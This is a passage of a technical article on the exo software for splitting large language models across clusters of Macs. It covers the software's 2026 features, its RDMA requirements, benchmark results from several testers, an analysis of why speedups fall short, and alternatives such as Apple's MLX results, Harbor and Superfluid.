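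The README demonstrates the whole process with a small model, Llama 3.2 1B at 4 bits. First, the user's program requests a preview of the valid placements, and exo returns each one with the memory it would use on every node. The example placement on a single computer is a pipeline that uses the ring method and takes up about 730 MB of memory.

The program then picks a placement and sends it back. exo confirms that it received the command, and the chosen nodes load their shards and warm up briefly. exo prefers nodes that have already downloaded more of the model, which can save a long wait with models of several hundred gigabytes.

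Now the program can send a question. exo sends a long prompt through a pipeline in pieces. EXO Labs introduced this improved prefill (prompt processing) in March 2026 and says it is up to 1.98 times as fast on two nodes, close to the maximum of 2. exo can send the program each token of the answer as soon as it is ready. The model stays in memory for further questions until the program deletes it.

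Users can manage the cluster and chat with the model on a dashboard in their web browser, without writing commands. Every node provides the dashboard and the API, so users no longer need to know which machine comes last, as they did in July 2024.

The API accepts four formats:

- OpenAI's Chat Completions, which the first version already supported
- OpenAI's newer Responses format
- Claude Messages, from Anthropic
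- the format of Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer

A coding assistant written for Claude can therefore send its requests to a model on the user's own Macs. Such assistants often run several agents at once, and exo has batched their requests by default since March 2026. The version EXO Labs benchmarked in 2024 apparently couldn't batch requests.

Adding a model has also become easier. In 2024 the Chinese blogger with three Mac Studios had to edit exo's code to load Llama 405B. Users can now add a model from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, with one command. Some models come with their own code, which exo doesn't run unless the user explicitly allows it.

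exo also includes a benchmark program that tries different placements and records the speed of prefill and decode and the peak memory use for each. This lets owners check whether exo's choice is the fastest one on their own machines.

### What the new version requires

EXO Labs still promises to connect "all your devices into an AI cluster", but the September 2026 README covers only Macs and Linux computers. Support for phones and tablets is gone, as is tinygrad, which had let the first version use Nvidia graphics cards. Geerling hoped that EXO Labs would restore support for the Raspberry Pi.

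On Linux, exo runs only on the main processor. EXO Labs described this limit in the README it published at the launch in December 2025, and was still working on support for graphics processors in September 2026. exo 1.0 would not use the two RTX 4090 cards in the 2024 demonstration.

RDMA has stricter requirements and works only on Macs with Thunderbolt 5, which include the M4 Pro Mac mini but not the basic M4 model. Macs with M5 Pro and M5 Max chips couldn't join a cluster at all until March 2026, because exo failed to read their memory use. Every machine needs macOS 26.2 or later, and EXO Labs advises users to install exactly the same version on all of them, including the beta number, because otherwise they may not find each other. The chips don't have to match. In *Different architecture M-chip connected over RDMA for inference*, an engineer at Apple confirms that a MacBook Pro with an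 M5 Pro can connect to a Mac Studio with an M3 Ultra. With tensor parallelism, though, the faster machine has to wait for the slower one each time they combine their results.

The owner also has to enable RDMA on each Mac in person by shutting it down, holding the power button for ten seconds to reach recovery mode, typing a command and restarting.

Each Mac in an RDMA cluster needs a cable to every other one. Geerling found no Thunderbolt 5 switch that could connect them all through a central box. Four Macs need six cables, which cost $420 at Apple's price of $70 each. By December 2025, he had seen no RDMA cluster with more than four Macs. Apple told him that five ports on the Mac Studio support RDMA, so direct cabling could in principle connect six machines with 15 cables. EXO Labs warns that the port next to the Ethernet socket doesn't work for RDMA.

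Older Macs can still pool their memory over an ordinary network connection, where a pipeline is usually the better choice.

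## Tests of the new version, December 2025 to late 2026

On the day EXO Labs released exo 1.0, Geerling published a test of it on the four Mac Studios borrowed from Apple, all with M3 Ultra chips. Two had 512 GB of memory and cost $11,699 each, and the other two had 256 GB and cost $8,099 each. Together they had 1.5 TB of memory and cost just under $40,000.

Geerling ran three large mixture-of-experts models with exo, which used RDMA, and with llama.cpp, which splits a model into a pipeline and can't use RDMA. AppleInsider gives the speeds, in tokens per second:

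| Model | Program | One Mac | Two Macs | Four Macs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | exo | 19.5 | 26.2 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | llama.cpp | 20.4 | 17.2 | 15.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 671B | exo | 21.1 | 27.8 | 32.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion | exo | too large | 21.6 | 28.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion | llama.cpp | too large | 18.5 | – |

On Qwen3, exo ran 1.34 times as fast on two Macs as on one, and 1.64 times as fast on four. Its gains on DeepSeek were slightly smaller, at 1.32 and 1.54 times. llama.cpp slowed down on Qwen3 as Macs were added, losing 16% of its speed on two and a quarter on four. exo had behaved the same way in 2024, when each Mac added to a cluster slowed down a single request.

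Geerling was surprised that llama.cpp also ran DeepSeek slightly faster on two Macs than on one, and wondered whether the network overhead was lower than expected. Low overhead can prevent a slowdown, but it can't make two Macs faster than one. The single Mac may have been short of memory, because DeepSeek takes up most of the memory of even a 512 GB Mac.

The comparison with llama.cpp involves differences in both how the model is split and how the devices are connected, but Weinbach's figures for Kimi K2 help separate the two effects. The model ran at 5 tokens per second over a standard connection between Mac Studios and at 25 with RDMA, a difference of 160 milliseconds per token. It has 61 layers, so if each layer requires two exchanges, each exchange would have taken about 1.3 milliseconds longer without RDMA. That is over four times the 300 microseconds Geerling gives for the delay without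 RDMA. Either the standard connection was slower in practice or something else also slowed the model.

For a model that fits on one Mac, the other three were poor value. DeepSeek generated 21.1 tokens per second on one $11,699 Mac, and the four-Mac cluster cost 3.4 times as much and was 1.5 times as fast. Kimi K2 is a better reason to buy more than one Mac, because it takes up over 600 GB, more than any single Mac can hold.

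### Crashes and cables

The cluster was fast when it worked, but Geerling often had to restart all four machines. The software was still a prerelease version, and the developers fixed many bugs during the test. Two of the Macs crashed and restarted even without exo or RDMA, when Geerling ran a standard supercomputer benchmark over Thunderbolt.

Upgrading macOS was also awkward. EXO Labs wants every machine on exactly the same version, but Geerling could not find a way to upgrade by remote command and had to click through the upgrade on each machine's screen.

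Geerling also doubted that the Thunderbolt plugs would stay in for long in a busy room. The DGX Spark has larger network sockets that grip the cable better and work with a central switch. Geerling suggested that Apple put the same kind on the Mac Studio, which would allow clusters of more than four Macs without a direct cable between every pair.

The Victor Babeș University of Medicine and Pharmacy in Timișoara, Romania, had similar trouble with its cluster of four Mac Studios. The university's *Project Report* says its staff first connected the machines only by Thunderbolt, with a cable between every pair. exo then found some of the machines but not others, depending on which connection came up first. Each connection had a temporary, self-assigned address, so exo had trouble telling the machines apart. The messages that coordinate the cluster also had to share the cables with the model's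 data.

The staff next tried Thunderbolt Bridge, a macOS feature that combines a Mac's Thunderbolt ports into one network connection. The machines could now reach each other more easily, but exo still failed in some runs, either while forming the cluster or during heavy transfers. The staff then connected each Mac to an ordinary Ethernet switch as a second network, and the cluster became stable immediately. Ethernet handled discovery, coordination and model downloads, while Thunderbolt carried the activations.

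Tensor parallelism remained unreliable. It worked with Llama 3.1 8B, but only intermittently with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters. The smaller gpt-oss-20b worked in some runs but failed repeatedly with certain ways of dividing the model. All three models were stable with pipeline parallelism, so the university made it the standard setting.

This gave up most of the benefit of RDMA, but UMFT gives no speeds, so it is unknown how much slower the cluster ran as a result. The models were also fairly small for such a cluster. At 4 bits, gpt-oss-120b needs roughly 60 GB, which a single well-equipped Mac Studio can hold.

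### Two Mac minis

SiliconBench, by Zhang and colleagues (September 2026), is the most detailed comparison of exo with its rivals. Two of its authors, including Cheema, are from EXO Labs. The team ran tests on one and then two Mac minis, each with an M4 Pro chip and 64 GB of memory, joined by Thunderbolt 5. They used an 8-bit version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters per token.

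The tests compared exo with llama.cpp and mlx_lm, the MLX developers' program for running language models. exo and mlx_lm used tensor parallelism over RDMA, and llama.cpp used a pipeline over the ordinary network software. The table gives results for prompts of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 tokens.

| | Decode, tokens/s (512 / 4,096 / 16,384) | Prefill, seconds (512 / 4,096 / 16,384) |
|---|---|---|
| exo, one Mac | 66.8 / 63.9 / 57.0 | 1.24 / 4.47 / 18.83 |
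| exo, two Macs | 87.0 / 85.1 / 78.3 | 0.57 / 2.48 / 11.22 |
| mlx_lm, one Mac | 49.3 / 48.0 / 43.7 | 1.32 / 4.96 / 22.84 |
| mlx_lm, two Macs | 63.3 / 62.7 / 57.7 | 0.65 / 2.89 / 13.63 |
| llama.cpp, one Mac | 40.0 / 39.0 / 35.7 | 0.88 / 5.63 / 25.01 |
| llama.cpp, two Macs | 32.4 / 31.2 / 29.9 | – |

exo's decode gain from the second Mac rose from 1.30 times for the shortest prompt to 1.37 for the longest, probably because a longer prompt fills a larger KV cache and the two machines share the work of reading that as well.

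mlx_lm gained almost as much, between 1.28 and 1.32 times. The two programs rely on the same communication library, JACCL, so most of the benefit of clustering seems to come from the software underneath exo. exo's larger advantage is on a single machine, where it was 35% faster than mlx_lm at the shortest prompt. After the two shorter prompts, exo on one Mac mini even generated text slightly faster than mlx_lm on two.

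Prefill improved more than decode. On two machines, exo read the 4,096-token prompt 1.8 times as fast and the 16,384-token prompt 1.7 times as fast. The speedup for the shortest prompt works out at 2.2 times, which is more than doubling the hardware should give. That figure comes from times of about a second or less, and Zhang and colleagues do not estimate how much the results vary between runs.

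A coding assistant typically sends long prompts and gets short replies, so the prefill gain matters more than the decode gain. At these speeds, one Mac mini would need 27.8 seconds to read 16,384 tokens and write 512, while two would need 17.8 seconds, making the whole request nearly 1.6 times as fast.

The model fits on one Mac mini, so the test doesn't cover exo's main purpose, which is running models too large for a single machine. SiliconBench also tests memory use, simultaneous requests and output accuracy, but only for nine other programs on single machines. Testing exo's accuracy would have been useful because in April EXO Labs had to fix a fault that corrupted the output of split models.

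### Why the gains fall short of 1.8 and 3.2

Geerling and SiliconBench both measured decode speedups of about 1.3 times on two machines, well below the maximum of 1.8 that EXO Labs advertises. Geerling's best speedup on four machines was 1.64 times, also well below the advertised maximum of 3.2.

A simple formula fits Geerling's results closely:

time per token = (work the machines can divide ÷ number of machines) + work they cannot divide

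DeepSeek took 47.4 milliseconds per token on one Mac and 36.0 on two. The 11.4 milliseconds saved should be half of the divisible work, so 22.8 milliseconds of the work is divisible and 24.6 is not. The formula then predicts 33.0 tokens per second on four Macs, and the measured speed was 32.5. For Qwen3, the same method gives 26.2 milliseconds of divisible work and 25.1 of indivisible work, and predicts 31.6 tokens per second on four Macs. The measured speed was 31.9.

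The time needed to read the parameters explains the 22.8 milliseconds. At 4 bits, DeepSeek requires reading about 18.5 GB per token, which takes an M3 Ultra 22.6 milliseconds. exo therefore seems to divide the reading almost perfectly, but reading takes only about half of the total time.

The source of the other 25 milliseconds is less clear. Network delay is probably a small part, because a single Mac exchanges no messages with other machines and still fits the formula. More likely causes are calculations that every machine repeats and the time needed to start many small operations on the graphics processor. The Mac minis do show a possible network delay. One mini takes 15 milliseconds, including 11 to read 3 GB, so halving the reading time should reduce the total to 9.5. The measured total was 11.5, and exchanging results may account for the extra 2 milliseconds.

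By the same formula, a speedup of 1.8 times on two machines requires the indivisible work to take at most 11% of the time on one machine. For a speedup of 3.2 times on four machines, the limit is about 8%. For Geerling's two models, the indivisible share was about half.

A large dense model would come much closer to the advertised figures, because the Macs would have to read far more data per token. An M3 Ultra takes 171 milliseconds to read a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. If the work that can't be split between machines still took 25 milliseconds, two Macs would be about 1.8 times as fast as one, and four about 2.9 times. The advertised figures are believable as a best case, but they are a poor guide to mixture-of-experts models, which include all three of the very large models in Geerling's test. Buyers who care mostly about long prompts may get closer to those figures, since exo's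 prefill gain on the Mac minis was 1.8 times at 4,096 tokens.

### MLX without exo, and Apple's Harbor

In October 2026 Apple published measurements of MLX on the newer Mac Studio with an M5 Ultra chip. The largest model was Meta's Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion per token. Voorhees (2026) reports in *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an Over 800 Billion Parameter Model* that Meta worked closely with Apple to make the model run on these machines.

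At 4 bits the model takes up about 493 GB. That leaves too little memory for the calculations on a 512 GB Mac, so Apple split the model across two and then four machines. On four machines with tensor parallelism, the model generated over 36 tokens per second after a prompt of 8,192 tokens. Apple did this without exo, so exo is not needed to run a model of this size on a cluster of Macs.

These results also help to explain exo's limits. At 36 tokens per second, each token takes about 28 milliseconds. Generating each token requires reading roughly 25 GB, which four M5 Ultras, at 1.2 TB/s each, can do in a little over 5 milliseconds. That leaves more than 22 milliseconds spent on other work, close to the 25 in Geerling's tests. The models and chips differ, but a similar delay without exo suggests that much of the delay comes from MLX or from the way these models work.

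Apple also found that a single M5 Ultra generated text 1.6 times as fast as an M3 Ultra and produced its first token up to 4.6 times as fast. Those tests used two dense models that fit on one machine. For such models, an owner of an M3 Ultra might do better to replace it with an M5 Ultra than to buy a second M3 Ultra, especially for long prompts. Replacing it would also avoid having to maintain a cluster.

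Apple may soon offer its own version of what exo adds to MLX. On 10 November 2026, Aaron Perris, who often reports on unreleased Apple products, posted a description of an app called Harbor. According to the description, as quoted in 男子ハック's *Apple、MacをローカルAIサーバー化する新アプリ「Harbor」を開発中か* (2026), a Japanese report on the leak, Harbor will detect Macs connected by Thunderbolt 5, pool their memory and download models without a command line.

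Harbor comes from Claris, a software company that Apple owns. A day later, Qureshi (2026) reported in *Apple’s Claris is Testing an App That Turns Macs into a Private AI Server* that Claris was taking sign-ups for a private preview. An App Store listing had appeared briefly, and Claris had announced no price, system requirements or release date. Harbor's promised features overlap heavily with exo's, but there are no public measurements to compare.

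### A full copy on every machine

Superfluid, an open-source program from the Melbourne company Base Compute, does not split the model. Its developers, Rathnayaka, Manchanayake and colleagues, argue in *Superfluid* (2026) that a split model is only as dependable as its weakest machine, because if one device slows down, the others have to wait for it, and if one leaves, it takes part of the model with it.

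Superfluid instead puts a complete copy of the model on every machine and gives each conversation to one of them. It uses each machine's measured speed and current queue to estimate when that machine could finish a new request, then picks the one that would finish first. Only the text, encoded as token numbers, crosses the network. If a machine fails partway through an answer, another continues it from the prompt and the text already written.

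For their main test, Rathnayaka and colleagues simulated an office with 64 users for an hour. They ran Qwen3-4B, a small model, on three Macs, a computer with an AMD chip and two with the Nvidia chip used in the DGX Spark, adding the machines one at a time. With one machine, the users received 112 tokens per second in total and typically waited 99 seconds for the first token of a reply. With six, they received 534 and waited 12 seconds. After 42 minutes the researchers cut off one of the Macs while the group was working on 61 requests, and the remaining machines completed all of them. Over the hour, Superfluid answered all 5,041 requests.

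Without any manual settings, the faster machines also did more of the work. The Nvidia and AMD machines each produced 114 to 122 tokens per second, compared with 71 to 73 for two of the Macs. In 2024 EXO Labs promised a cluster that mixed different makes of hardware, and Superfluid provides one for models this small.

A larger test used twelve M3 Ultra Mac Studios and a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Superfluid served 38,563 requests without a failure. The paper's headline speed of 10,656 tokens per second includes 9,249 prompt tokens and only 1,407 answer tokens. With shorter prompts and fewer simulated agents, the machines generated 3,072 answer tokens per second.

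Rathnayaka and colleagues did not run exo for comparison, but the SiliconBench figures allow one. Two Mac minis running separate copies of the model with exo could serve two users at 66.8 tokens per second each, or about 134 in total. Working together on one request, they served a single user at 87 tokens per second. Separate copies are therefore better for a busy office, but one person would get faster answers by splitting the model across both machines.

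Copying a model to every machine works only if the whole model fits on each one. A Superfluid fleet of twelve 512 GB Macs has about 6 TB of memory in total, but it could not serve Muse Spark Open, which Apple ran by splitting it across two Macs.
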